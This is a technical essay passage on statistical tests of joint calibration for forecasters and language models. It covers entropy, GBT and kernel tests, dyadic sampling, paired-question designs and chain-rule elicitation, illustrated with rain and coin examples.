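Knüppel and colleagues use a proper scoring rule as the summary function and propose two tests that compare a joint prediction's actual score with the score it should get if it is right. The *entropy test* uses a t-test to check whether the actual score minus the expected score averages zero. Spiegelhalter's Z makes the same comparison with the Brier score of single questions. The *generalized Box transform (GBT) test* uses the whole distribution of scores. For each forecast, it calculates the probability that an outcome drawn from the forecast would score no worse than the actual outcome, then tests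 whether these probabilities are uniformly distributed.

These tests can be powerful with many variables, but weak for pairs. In one simulation, the forecasts used a correlation of 0.5 between normally distributed variables when the true correlation was 0.4. With 200 forecasts, the tests based on the log score rejected calibration at these rates:

| Number of variables | Entropy test | GBT test |
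|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 8% |
| 4 | 57% | 39% |
| 10 | 100% | 97% |

Both tests rejected calibrated forecasts about 5% of the time, so with two variables they barely detected the error.

### A blind spot for missing dependence

The entropy test with the log score can't detect the independent forecaster's error at all, however many pairs there are. This forecaster's joint log loss is the sum of its two single-question losses. Its single predictions are right, so each loss has the average that the forecaster expects, and therefore so does their sum. In the rain example:

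| Outcome | Log loss | Forecast probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wet | 0.713 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| One wet | 1.561 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| Both dry | 2.408 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Average loss | | 1.222 | 1.222 |

Pic and colleagues note that a calibrated forecaster's expected score equals the expected score calculated from its own probabilities. As this example shows, the two can also be equal when the forecaster is not calibrated.

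A short calculation gives the general rule. If the single predictions are right, changing the probability of "both yes" by some amount changes "both no" by the same amount and each mixed cell by the opposite amount. The average log loss therefore differs from what the forecaster expects by

(forecast P(both yes) − true P(both yes)) × ln(forecast odds ratio).

If a forecaster predicts independence, the predicted odds ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the difference is zero whatever the true dependence is. The difference is also small if the forecaster predicts only weak dependence. But the test can easily detect a forecaster who predicts dependence where there is none. If rain in the towns were independent and someone used the rain table, with its odds ratio of 12, the average loss would be 0.11 × ln 12 ≈ 0.27 nats higher than expected. The entropy test would detect this with 80% power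 from about 60 pairs.

Using the four-cell Brier score in the entropy test would help only a little. The independent forecaster's forecasts imply an average score of 0.664, but its actual average is 0.628. Detecting this gap takes roughly 600 pairs, and the result is misleading because a better-than-expected score suggests underconfidence. With the energy score, detection would take nearly 3,000 pairs.

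The GBT test can detect the missing dependence with the log score, because the forecast gives the right average loss but the wrong distribution of losses. Under the forecast, the lowest loss should occur on 49% of days, the middle one on 42% and the highest on 9%, but they actually occur on 60%, 20% and 20%. A chi-square test of these three counts would need about 35 pairs for 80% power.

The GBT test also fails when the odds are even. A forecaster who gives each question a probability of 0.5 and assumes independence gives every combination of answers 0.25, so its log loss is always ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Because this score is the same whichever answers occur, no test based on it alone can detect dependence. Under the definitions used by Knüppel and colleagues, the difference in the entropy test is always zero. In the GBT test, every possible outcome ties with the actual one, and breaking the ties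 at random, as they specify for discrete outcomes, gives uniformly distributed values whichever answers occur. The four-cell Brier score and the energy score are also constant in this case.

This is a serious weakness for testing language models, because even odds leave the most room for dependence. The residual-product test still works. Each product is 0.25 if the answers match and −0.25 if they don't, so the test amounts to counting matches. The CopPIT also works, because it separates "both no" from "both yes" and from the mixed results.

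Knüppel and colleagues use the term "blind spot" for a different weakness of the entropy test, which is that overconfidence in some periods can cancel underconfidence in others. They tested a model of US economic growth, inflation and interest rates that assumed constant volatility. The GBT test rejected the model at every forecast horizon, but the entropy test did not reject it at any of them.

In their study of daily returns on ten stock indexes, the entropy test did reject a forecast that treated the indexes as independent, unlike in the example above. They used the energy score, which can respond to missing dependence because it isn't a sum of single-variable scores. Having ten variables and about 2,500 days of data probably also helped.

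### Kernel tests

Kernel tests check the full definition of joint calibration without bins. Each pair of questions has four possible combinations of outcomes. The residual for a combination is 1 if it occurred, or 0 if it didn't, minus its forecast probability. The test compares every pair of questions with every other pair by multiplying their residuals for each combination and adding the four products. It weights each sum by a *kernel*, a function that is larger the more similar the two forecasts are. The weighted sums average zero if the forecaster is calibrated. Otherwise the average is positive, because similar forecasts tend to be wrong in the same direction.

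If the independent forecaster gives the same joint prediction every day, all the weights are 1. Each cell is wrong by 0.11, so the expected value is 4 × 0.11² ≈ 0.048, the same as the forecaster's excess Brier score. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) proved that, with a suitable kernel, the expected value is zero only for a calibrated forecaster.

They also compared ways of calculating p-values. Formulas guaranteed to hold for any data were so conservative that the tests rarely detected miscalibration. An approximation based on resampling rejected calibrated forecasters at about the intended rate and often detected two kinds of miscalibrated forecaster.

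*Calibration tests beyond classification* (Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten, 2022) extended the method to forecasts of any kind, including forecasts of several numbers at once. The extended method draws an artificial outcome from each forecast. The forecaster is calibrated exactly when forecasts paired with real outcomes have the same distribution as forecasts paired with artificial ones.

A kernel test covers every kind of miscalibration, so it can reject a joint prediction because of errors in its single-question predictions alone. It is a useful overall check, but it can't replace a test aimed at dependence.

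### Pairs that share a question or a topic

All of these p-values assume that the pairs are independent of one another, which isn't true of pairs that share a question.

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 answers a 0.9 chance of being right and correctly predicts a correlation of 0.2 between errors, which is a covariance of 0.018. If a tester applies the residual-product test to all 4,950 pairs as if they were independent, the standard error is about 0.002. But the average residual product depends only on the total number of errors in the batch. With 10 errors, the expected number, the average is about −0.001, and the test rejects the model with a Z of almost −10. The model passes only if it makes 23, 24 or 25 errors, so a test that ignores the overlap between pairs would reject it most of the time, even though it is perfectly calibrated.

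Putting each question in only one of 50 pairs doesn't solve the problem if the questions share a cause of error, as in the earlier example of 200 answers from one subject. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes the same problem in a method for grading human experts.

Testers therefore need questions from many topics and should treat each topic as one observation. They can average *D* within each topic and calculate the standard error from how much these averages vary between topics. They can also use the *bootstrap*, which draws whole topics at random with replacement, recalculates the result each time and uses the variation in results as a measure of uncertainty. *RevealBelief* (Wang, Wang and Cai, 2026) does this for a system that answers several related questions about a partly hidden scene. It resamples whole families of scenes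 or whole physical spaces 2,000 times, which keeps related questions together.

If some pairs combine two topics, the topics are no longer separate observations. The simplest solution is to put topics into larger groups and form pairs only within a group. A standard error based on only a few topics or groups is unreliable, however many pairs there are.

### Running several tests

A tester who checks all six quantities in the earlier table at the 5% level could falsely reject a calibrated forecaster up to 30% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the six would use 0.83%. In the rain example, the residual-product test would then need about 44 pairs instead of 29. Choosing one main test of dependence in advance and using the others to explain a rejection requires fewer pairs.

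Repeatedly checking the results as they arrive also increases the risk of false rejections. Allen and colleagues recommend using *e-values*, measures of evidence that average at most 1 if the forecaster is calibrated. The tester multiplies them as new outcomes arrive and rejects calibration at the 5% level if the product ever reaches 20. The chance of a false rejection stays at or below 5% even if the tester looks after every outcome and stops at any time. With three summary functions, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 60.

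## Choosing the pairs of questions

A joint test can detect missing dependence only if some of its pairs have dependent answers, and most random pairs of questions don't. Suppose one random pair in 100 is as closely related as the two towns in the rain example, and the answers in the other 99 pairs are independent. The average residual product falls from 0.11 to 0.0011, but its standard deviation stays at about 0.21. The residual-product test would need about 290,000 random pairs for 80% power. A tester who could tell in advance which pairs were related would need only 29 related pairs.

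### The bag of coins

*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bag of coins. Each coin has its own probability of heads, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. For each toss, someone draws a coin at random, tells the forecaster which coin it is, and puts it back afterwards.

The probability of heads on any single toss is 1/2. But a head is evidence that the coin favours heads, so the probability of heads on a second toss of the same coin is 2/3. Two tosses of one coin therefore have a probability of 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed result. A forecaster who treats all tosses as independent gives each of the four results 1/4. On two tosses of the same coin, this forecaster's excess log score is

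⅔ ln(4/3) + ⅓ ln(2/3) ≈ 0.057 nats.

For tosses of two different coins, assuming independence is correct and the excess is zero. If the bag holds 1,000 coins, two random tosses have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of using the same coin, so the average excess over random pairs is 0.000057 nats.

Larger batches help only slowly. Ten random tosses contain 45 pairs, but only about 4.4% of such batches include the same coin more than once. The independent forecaster's excess loss on the whole batch is about 0.0025 nats, out of a total loss of 6.93 nats.

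Osband and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With *n* tosses from a bag of *M* coins, where *n* is much smaller than *M*, the independent forecaster's excess is at most of order *n*³/*M*. If no coin repeats, the best forecast also gives every sequence of heads and tails a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so the excess is zero. If a coin repeats, the excess is at most the independent forecaster's entire loss, *n* ln 2, because the best forecast's log loss can't be negative. The probability of a repeat is roughly *n*²/2*M*, and multiplying it by *n* ln 2 gives the bound. A small random batch therefore measures little more than the quality of the single predictions.

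Tossing one coin repeatedly, which Osband and colleagues call *monadic sampling*, fails as a remedy, as their second proposition shows. Suppose a forecaster ignores which coin is in use and treats every toss as a toss of the same coin with an unknown bias. When the batch contains only one coin, this forecast is exactly right and gets the best possible score, whatever the size of the batch. With the full bag, however, a single head would lead the forecaster to give every coin a 2/3 chance of heads, and it could never learn that one coin is more likely to land heads than another.

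The expected excess scores for batches of ten tosses from a bag of 1,000 coins show what each kind of batch can detect:

| Coins in the batch | Forecaster who assumes independence | Forecaster who treats all coins as one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random draws | 0.0025 | 0.52 |
| One coin, repeated | 1.08 | 0 |
| Two coins, repeated at random | 0.77 | 0.51 |

Drawing pairs at random easily detects a forecaster who sees dependence where there is none, but almost never detects one who misses real dependence. Repeating one coin does the reverse, and repeating two coins detects both kinds of forecaster.

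### Dyadic sampling

The last row of the table is *dyadic sampling*, the method that Osband and colleagues recommend. It works for any kind of input, meaning whatever the forecaster sees before making a prediction, such as a coin, an image or a question:

1. Draw two inputs independently at random. These are the *anchors*.
2. Fill a batch of ten places, choosing one of the two anchors at random for each place.
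3. Obtain an outcome for every place in the batch.
4. Find the probability that the forecaster gives to the whole sequence of ten outcomes, and take minus its logarithm.
5. Repeat with new anchors, and average the losses.

*Polyadic sampling* is the general version with any number of anchors. As that number grows, repeats become rare again and the method approaches ordinary random sampling.

With two anchors, 99.8% of batches of ten contain both. On average, half of the 45 pairs in a batch repeat an anchor and the other half combine the two, so the same batch penalizes both missing and invented dependence.

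Many forecasting systems don't directly give the joint probability used in the fourth step. They represent their uncertainty with a collection of alternative models, each of which treats the outcomes as independent. The tester multiplies the probabilities within each model, then averages the products across models. If one model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average for a single toss is 0.5. For two heads, the average is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, not the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent, so the combined forecast has dependence that neither model has on its own.

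This calculation also explains why testers can't use very large random batches. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues point out that the computation a test requires grows exponentially with batch size. When inputs repeat, a test can evaluate each distinct input once and count the log-probability of its label as many times as the input occurs. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses this shortcut for larger batches with more anchors.

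### Tests on artificial data

Osband and colleagues first tried dyadic sampling on *logistic regression*, a model that turns a weighted sum of numbers into a probability of yes. Each input was a list of random numbers, and a hidden list of weights determined the probability of each answer. They compared three forecasters, all of which correctly gave each answer, taken alone, a probability of 0.5. The first treated all answers as independent. The second predicted the right dependence between repeats of one input but wrongly predicted dependence between different inputs. The third averaged its predictions over every possible list of weights, in proportion to each list's true probability, which gives the best possible joint predictions.

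The scores measured how far each forecaster fell short of one that knew the hidden weights, so even the best forecaster's score was above zero. With random inputs of five or more numbers, the best forecaster's score was still more than half that of the forecaster that assumed independence, even in batches of 10,000. Dyadic batches of only ten separated the two clearly, even with much longer inputs. Monadic batches of ten could not distinguish the best forecaster from the one that invented dependence.

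Random pairs are less useful when inputs are longer, because two long lists of random numbers usually have little in common. If the answers contain almost no noise, knowing how the answers to two random inputs depend on each other improves the joint log score by 0.19 nats on average when each input has two numbers, but by only about 0.002 nats when each has 100. When the two inputs are identical, the improvement is about 0.69 nats at any length.

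Neural networks had already shown large differences in joint predictions in an earlier benchmark by Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*. For each problem, a small random network generated yes/no labels, and seven methods learned from a sample of them. The inputs had only two numbers, so random batches of ten were informative enough. Here are the scores of four of the methods, again relative to someone who knew the network that generated the labels:

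| Method | Single-question score | Joint score, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The *prior functions* are fixed random networks, one added to each member of the ensemble to keep the members' predictions different where there is little training data. Langevin sampling draws many plausible networks. With unlimited computing it would approach the ideal answer, but even on these small problems it took orders of magnitude more computation than the competing methods. Accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) barely differed among the seven methods, so someone using only these standard measures would have had no reason to prefer the ensemble with prior functions.

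The 2022 work extended the testbed to inputs of 10 and 100 numbers. With 100 numbers, random batches of ten revealed no significant differences beyond those in the single-question scores. Dyadic batches clearly separated the methods and ranked them much as random batches had with two numbers. With random batches, the advantage of prior functions seemed to disappear once inputs had more than two numbers. Dyadic sampling showed that it was still large, and that it persisted with larger training sets as inputs grew longer.

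The same group (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) later used the method in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* to settle a disagreement about *bootstrapping*, which here means training each member of an ensemble on a different random part of the data. They changed a quarter of the "1" labels in the training data to "0", which made some labels much noisier than others. Bootstrapping then significantly improved the joint predictions but not the single ones. Without the changed labels, it did not improve on a well-tuned ensemble with prior functions.

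### Real data and altered images

To check whether the results were peculiar to artificial data, Osband and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten standard datasets, including measurements of iris flowers, credit records, handwritten digits and small photographs. They trained each method on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and on the full dataset. After tuning, the methods' single-question scores did not differ significantly, but their dyadic scores differed a lot. The dyadic scores had a correlation of 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99) with those on the artificial problems. The correlation was similar when only the full datasets were used, and it held within each dataset except the iris flowers, where it was not significant.

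In real datasets, each image has one label, so a repeated image always has the same outcome, whereas a coin flipped again can land differently. A system could exploit this by detecting exact copies and giving them the same label. Osband and colleagues therefore tried a variant for photographs, *augmented dyadic sampling*, which randomly crops and flips each copy before showing it to the system. The label stays the same, so a good forecaster has to recognize that the altered copies come from the same image.

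All the systems had worse joint scores on the altered images, but comparing them gave the same result. The best was still a network with an *epinet*, a small added network that estimates uncertainty. The original results were therefore probably not due to systems detecting exact copies. But random cropping and flipping are common ways to vary training images, so this variant is still a fairly easy test of whether a system recognizes related inputs.

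### The link to decisions

A guarantee that good joint predictions lead to good decisions is weak evidence of how much they help in practice. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example in which they are essential. A player faces a row of slot machines. All but one pay out at random on half of their plays. The remaining machine either always pays or never pays, with equal probability. The single prediction for every machine is 0.5, so a player who uses only single predictions can't tell which machine is worth investigating. Joint predictions for two plays of each machine identify it, because it is the only machine whose two results must match. The player can then play it once to learn whether to use it forever or avoid it.

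In a larger game, Osband and colleagues had players choose among 1,000 actions 50,000 times, with a hidden network determining how often each action gave a reward. The players used *Thompson sampling*. Before each choice, the player draws one plausible version of the hidden network from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that version were true. Methods with better joint scores on the testbed lost less reward in the game. The methods' single-question scores had no significant relationship with the reward they lost.

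*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) repeated this with longer inputs. Performance had a correlation of 0.73 with the quality of joint predictions and −0.01 with the quality of single predictions. The paper found the same pattern in a set of tasks where actions have delayed consequences.

Single predictions may still matter for reward despite these correlations. After tuning, the methods' single-question scores were nearly equal, so they could explain little of the difference in reward. A method with much worse single predictions would probably have done badly too. The evidence for dyadic scores in particular is partly indirect, because the joint scores in *The Neural Testbed* came from random batches of short inputs. The main reason to link dyadic scores to decisions is that dyadic sampling ranks the methods in a similar order on longer inputs.

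### What two anchors can miss

Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic and say that someone could design a forecaster that does very well on it but very badly on large random batches. Three questions are enough for an example. Suppose questions A and B are whether two fair coins land heads, and C is whether the coins land the same way. Any two of the three answers are independent, so a forecaster that assumes independence is right about every pair. But the first two answers determine the third, so only four of the eight combinations can occur. The forecaster gives those four a total probability of 0.5 instead of 1, so its excess on the three questions together is ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

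They argue that, for most practical problems, a forecaster that is right about every pair of inputs will also be roughly right about larger sets. Their mathematical argument covers only *Gaussian processes*, models in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The means and the covariances between pairs fully determine that distribution. If a batch repeats its two anchors often enough, a forecaster can score well only if its means and covariance for them are nearly right. When this is true of every pair of anchors, the whole distribution is nearly right. The argument also assumes a finite set of inputs and the same kind of random noise in the forecast and in reality. There is no equivalent guarantee for yes/no questions, as the three coin questions show.

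### From inputs to prompts

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) applied dyadic sampling to *reward models*, which predict which of two responses to a prompt a person would prefer. It tested two reward models built on Google's Gemini Nano language model, one with a single small network on top and the other with an ensemble of ten. After training on 40,000 comparisons, the two had similar single-question scores, but the ensemble had a much better dyadic joint score.

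That experiment was more like the bag of coins than a quiz. The preferences came from a simulated rater, whose labels agreed only about 62% of the time when it judged the same comparison twice. Some of the uncertainty about a repeated comparison was therefore due to chance, and the reward model had to estimate how much.

A factual question has one right answer, however often it is asked. Suppose a forecaster must answer ten times whether it rained in town A on a particular past day, and it gives rain a probability of 0.7. If it treats the ten answers as separate chance events, its expected joint log loss is 10 × 0.611 = 6.11 nats. If it treats them as necessarily the same, its expected loss is 0.611 nats, as for a single question. Exact repetition therefore tests only whether the forecaster treats its doubt as ignorance of a fixed fact or as chance, not whether its probabilities reflect how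 different facts are related.

This matters for dyadic batches too. Here are the expected losses when a batch of ten contains copies of both rain questions:

| Forecaster | Expected joint log loss |
|---|---|
| Multiplies all ten probabilities | 6.11 |
| Knows that copies match, treats the towns as independent | 1.22 |
| Knows that copies match, knows how the towns are related | 1.09 |

The best and worst forecasters differ by 5.0 nats, of which 4.9 come from recognizing repeated questions and 0.13 from understanding the weather. A language model could gain almost all of this by following the rule that identical questions have identical answers. For factual questions, it therefore makes more sense to ask each question once and choose different questions whose answers should be related.

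### Related pairs

The following design is an inference from the published results, and the experiments with dyadic sampling did not test it on factual questions. It replaces repeated inputs with pairs of questions that depend on the same missing information. These examples all concern a bridge in some small town:

| Relation | Example | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded copy | "Did the bridge open before 1930?" and "Was the bridge open by the end of 1929?" | Whether the model recognizes the same question |
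| Shared premise | "Did the bridge open before 1930?" and "Is the bridge older than the town hall?" | Whether doubt about one date affects both answers |
| Shared source | Two facts that appear in the same article about the town | Whether not knowing one document affects both answers |
| Shared entity | The date of the bridge and the name of its architect | Whether not knowing about the bridge affects both answers |
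| Unrelated | The date of the bridge and the melting point of a metal | Whether the model invents dependence |

Pairing a question with a reworded copy is like pairing a photograph with a cropped copy. It is a useful check, but other related pairs test more. Pairs with a shared premise should usually have the strongest dependence, because one specific fact affects both answers. Questions about the same entity may have little or no dependence, since a model could have learned a building's date from one source and its architect from another. The tester doesn't have to know the true dependence in advance and can estimate its average strength from the outcomes of many similar pairs.

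The tester should word the questions in a consistent direction, for example so that yes always means older or larger, because positive and negative covariances can cancel if the directions are mixed. If a bridge turns out to be older than the model expected, yes becomes more likely for both "Did it open before 1930?" and "Is it older than the town hall?" Replacing the first question with "Did it open after 1930?" reverses the dependence. Consistent wording isn't enough when testing whether the model's own answers are correct, because the direction of the dependence then also depends on which answers the model gives.

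As in Ali's experiment, asking the same few questions many times cannot replace asking many different ones. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026), for example, had eight classifiers answer each of 20 prompts 100 times. Across prompts, the correlation between two classifiers' answers was as high as 0.69. Across repeated calls on one prompt, the average correlations were only between −0.10 and 0.15, and just one of the 20 prompts showed significant dependence, which is the number expected by chance. These correlations are between classifiers rather than questions, but the same reasoning applies.

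### Control pairs

Unrelated pairs show whether a model predicts dependence where there is none, and help separate real dependence from errors in the single predictions. The simplest way to make them is to recombine the questions from the related pairs. If A₁ and B₁ are related questions on one topic, and A₂ and B₂ are related questions on another, the unrelated pairs are A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁. The related and unrelated pairs then contain exactly the same questions, so a difference between the two sets can't be due to one having harder questions.

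Let *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂ and *b*₂ be the residuals of the four questions. The average residual product of the related pairs minus that of the control pairs is

½(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂) − ½(*a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁) = ½(*a*₁ − *a*₂)(*b*₁ − *b*₂).

Subtracting the average residual product in the control pairs from the average in the related pairs cancels any error in the single predictions that is the same for both topics. Suppose each topic's questions behave like the two rain questions, but the forecaster predicts 0.9 for every question instead of 0.7. The residual product averages 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15 in the related pairs and 0.04 in the control pairs. The difference is 0.11, which is the true covariance. The tester can compare it with the difference the forecaster predicted.

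With forecasts of 0.7 and a true covariance of 0.11, this correction raises the number of related pairs the test needs from about 29 to about 58, in 29 sets of two topics each. Each set counts as one observation because its related and control pairs share questions.

The two topics should also come from the same subject. Otherwise, as in the earlier example of history and chemistry, differences in accuracy between subjects can look like dependence. A control made from two chemistry topics removes this effect. To test whether the model accounts for differences between subjects, testers can add mixed-subject controls and report them separately.

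Results from related pairs don't carry over to random pairs. For example, a forecaster could give every pair the same slight positive dependence, equal to the average over all pairs. It would be jointly calibrated on random pairs but would understate the dependence in related pairs and overstate it in unrelated ones. Combining related and unrelated pairs in their natural proportions would hide both errors, so the tester should report each kind separately.

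### Selection without outcomes

Whichever pairs a tester uses, the choice must not depend on how the answers turned out. Suppose the answers in 100 pairs are independent, each answer is yes with probability 0.7, and the forecaster knows this. On average, nine pairs have two noes, with a residual product of 0.49, and 49 have two yeses, with a product of 0.09. If the tester keeps the 20 pairs with the largest products because they look most related, their average is

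(9 × 0.49 + 11 × 0.09)/20 = 0.27.

The true covariance is zero, and 0.27 is larger than 0.21, the highest covariance that two answers with these probabilities can have. Less obvious forms of selection cause the same problem. A tester might concentrate on topics where the model made several mistakes, or discard related pairs because their answers didn't seem connected. A tester can use one set of questions to find promising topics, as long as they use new questions to measure the dependence.

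Choosing pairs by the model's forecasts is safer than choosing them by the outcomes, because a jointly calibrated forecaster stays calibrated on any set of pairs selected by its joint predictions alone. A tester can choose questions to which the model gives probabilities near 0.5, since these leave the most room for dependence. But choosing only pairs for which the model predicts strong dependence would leave out those whose dependence it fails to predict, so subject matter is a better guide when such failures are the main concern.

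A tester can also find related questions automatically by comparing their wording. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems on a Benchmark?* (2026) predicts whether an AI system will answer a benchmark question correctly, partly from the residuals on the 30 most similar questions whose results are already known. It measures similarity by the runs of three to five characters that two questions share. A tester could use the same measure to propose pairs, although it would miss questions that depend on the same fact but share few words.

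## Obtaining a joint prediction from a language model

The simplest way to get a joint prediction from a language model is to ask about each town in a separate session and multiply the answers. If the model gives rain a probability of 0.7 both times, the joint probability of rain in both towns is 0.49. But the tester introduces the assumption that the towns are independent by multiplying, since neither session contains anything about the other. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, rejects this construction for the same reason.

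Pairing up many answers from each session doesn't help, because the draws are independent. The product of the separate probabilities is a useful baseline for joint scores, but testing its calibration doesn't show whether the model accounts for the towns' shared weather.

### Asking for the four probabilities

The tester can ask for the whole table in one prompt:

> Towns A and B are neighbours on the same coast. Give the probability of each outcome for tomorrow: rain in both towns, rain in A only, rain in B only, rain in neither. The four probabilities must add up to 100%.

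A reply of 60%, 10%, 10% and 20% is a complete joint prediction. To ask about whether the model's answers are correct instead of about events, a tester would show the model its two answers and ask how likely it is that both are right, only the first, only the second, or neither.

The percentages in such a reply are text the model wrote, and they can differ from the probabilities it uses to choose its words. *Probability Contracts* (2026) distinguishes written percentages, the probabilities of the next piece of text, and the probability of an exact string, and points out that each needs an explicit link to the event in question. For example, the probability that the model writes the exact sentence "It will rain in both towns" is not the probability of rain in both towns, because many other sentences mean the same thing.

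If the tester can see the next-token probabilities, they can label the four outcomes with letters and read off the probability of each letter. Suppose the letters get 0.48, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.16, with the other 0.20 going to other text. Dividing each by their total of 0.80 gives the true rain table. *Probability Contracts* also records this total, because a low one means the model would probably have written something other than one of the letters.

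Asking for the table has two other drawbacks. With ten questions, the table would need 1,024 probabilities, most of them tiny. The prompt also draws attention to the relationship between the towns, so a model might fill in the table accurately but fail to account for that relationship when planning a trip along the coast.

### Revealing one answer

The *chain rule* builds the table from simpler questions:

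P(A's answer and B's answer) = P(A's answer) × P(B's answer, given A's answer)

The tester first asks the model, "What is the probability of rain in town A tomorrow?" The tester then makes two copies of the conversation, adding "Suppose it does rain in A. What is the probability of rain in B?" to one and "Suppose A stays dry. What is the probability of rain in B?" to the other. If the model answers 0.7, 0.86 and 0.33, its answers imply a probability of 0.7 × 0.86 ≈ 0.6 that it rains in both towns and 0.3 × 0.67 ≈ 0.2 that both stay dry.

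With more questions, the tester can keep revealing one answer at a time in the same way. The joint log score requires only the answers that occurred. If both towns were wet, the loss is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.86, so the tester doesn't have to ask about a dry day in A. This is convenient for factual questions, where one of the two continuations is always false and a well-informed model may object to it. However, the residual-product test also uses the predicted covariance, which normally requires both continuations.

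The prompt must make clear that the first answer is a fact about the world, because the model's own earlier "yes" is not evidence of rain. A model given only that "yes" may raise its probability for B just because doing so fits its earlier answer, and the tester would mistake this for knowledge about the weather.

### Reversing the order

The tester can also ask about B first, then reveal its answer before asking about A. Both orders should give the same table, because they describe the same four outcomes. *CONTESTS* (2024) uses a made-up two-word text, in which each word is "yes" or "no", to show how badly the two orders can disagree. If the second word is "yes" with probability 0.9, and the first is "yes" with probability 0.9 given that the second is, then both are "yes" with probability 0.81. If starting with the first word gives 0.1 and 0.1 instead, the probability that both are "yes"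 is 0.01.

A less obvious failure is possible with the rain questions. Suppose a model correctly uses news from A to predict B, but ignores news from B when predicting A:

| Order | Both wet | Only A wet | Only B wet | Both dry | Excess log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B first | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.133 |
| Average of the two | 0.545 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.145 | 0.034 |

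Both orders give each town a 0.7 chance of rain, so checking the single predictions would not reveal the problem.

Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, tested models that predict one column of a table from the others. They compared the joint predictions from the two chain-rule orders. They also ran a weaker check, comparing a model's direct prediction of one column with the average of its predictions given each possible value of another column, weighted by the probability the model gave each value. For one bottle of wine, a model's direct prediction of quality differed greatly from the weighted average of its predictions for a red and a white. Every model failed both checks on every dataset. These models build joint predictions from the same chain rule, though they are not language models.

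Klötergens and colleagues also prove that such a disagreement sets a minimum on the error. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two tables is 0.22 in the rain example. The two excess log scores must add up to at least the square of this number, or 0.048 nats, and here they add up to 0.133. The tester can calculate the minimum without knowing any outcomes. But agreement between the tables doesn't prove that a model is right, since a forecaster who always says 0.7 gives the same table in both orders and still misses all the dependence between the questions.

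The comparison is valid only if both orders cover the same event. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some studies of forward and backward text prediction had compared different quantities. Without a marker for the start of the text, the forward calculation omits the first token's probability and the backward calculation omits the last token's.

For opinions, an effect of order isn't necessarily a mistake. Kang cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest and trustworthy when that question came first, and 57% when it came after the same question about Al Gore. Kang also tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 18 pairs of questions, mostly from old opinion surveys. He inserted each possible answer to the first question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then read the model's probabilities for the second. In one pair,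 the probability of "yes" to a question was 0.99 higher when it came second than when it came first.

The experiment also showed a problem for any joint test that uses next-token probabilities. In 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the measured probabilities were above 0.99 or below 0.01. Predictions this confident can show almost no dependence between the two answers. Swapping the letters assigned to the two answers also changed the result of Kang's main test in 4 of 13 pairs. Kang therefore recommends checking that the probabilities are spread out, and trying both assignments of letters, before interpreting the probabilities. The experiment used one small model with its reasoning mode off, so larger models may behave differently.

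### What exchangeability requires

Outcomes are *exchangeable* if their order carries no information. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, half of whom have finished. A language model reads the first 50 results and generates the rest one at a time. Since the patients' order is arbitrary, a sequence of results should have the same probability in any order.

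When two questions have different subjects, we have to keep track of which answer belongs to which question. If town A is in a rainforest and town B is in a desert, "A wet, B dry" is far more probable than "A dry, B wet". This is consistent with exchangeability, which requires only that "A wet, B dry" have the same probability whichever town comes first in the conversation.

Exchangeability implies the *martingale property*. Before any new data arrive, a model's prediction for a later outcome must equal its prediction for the next one. Having the model generate patients in between therefore can't change its prediction on average, because invented patients contain no new information. For the rain questions, the probability of rain in B, averaged over whether it rains in A, must likewise equal the direct answer: 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.7.

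### The martingale tests

Falck and colleagues used two main checks. The first compared the average of the first generated outcomes with that of later ones. The second tested whether an outcome was as strongly related to a distant later outcome as to a nearby one. The second check matters for joint prediction because, if all the outcomes are tosses of one coin with an unknown bias, any two tosses must have the same covariance, however far apart they are.

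They tested several models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by comparing their results with those of an ideal Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. With 50 coin tosses in the prompt, most models passed this test when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. The models failed more often when they generated 100. With 100 numbers from a bell curve in the prompt and 50 more to generate, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

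Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly uncertainty about the coin shrank as they added more tosses to the prompt. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for the ideal learner, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained only a few tosses. They concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

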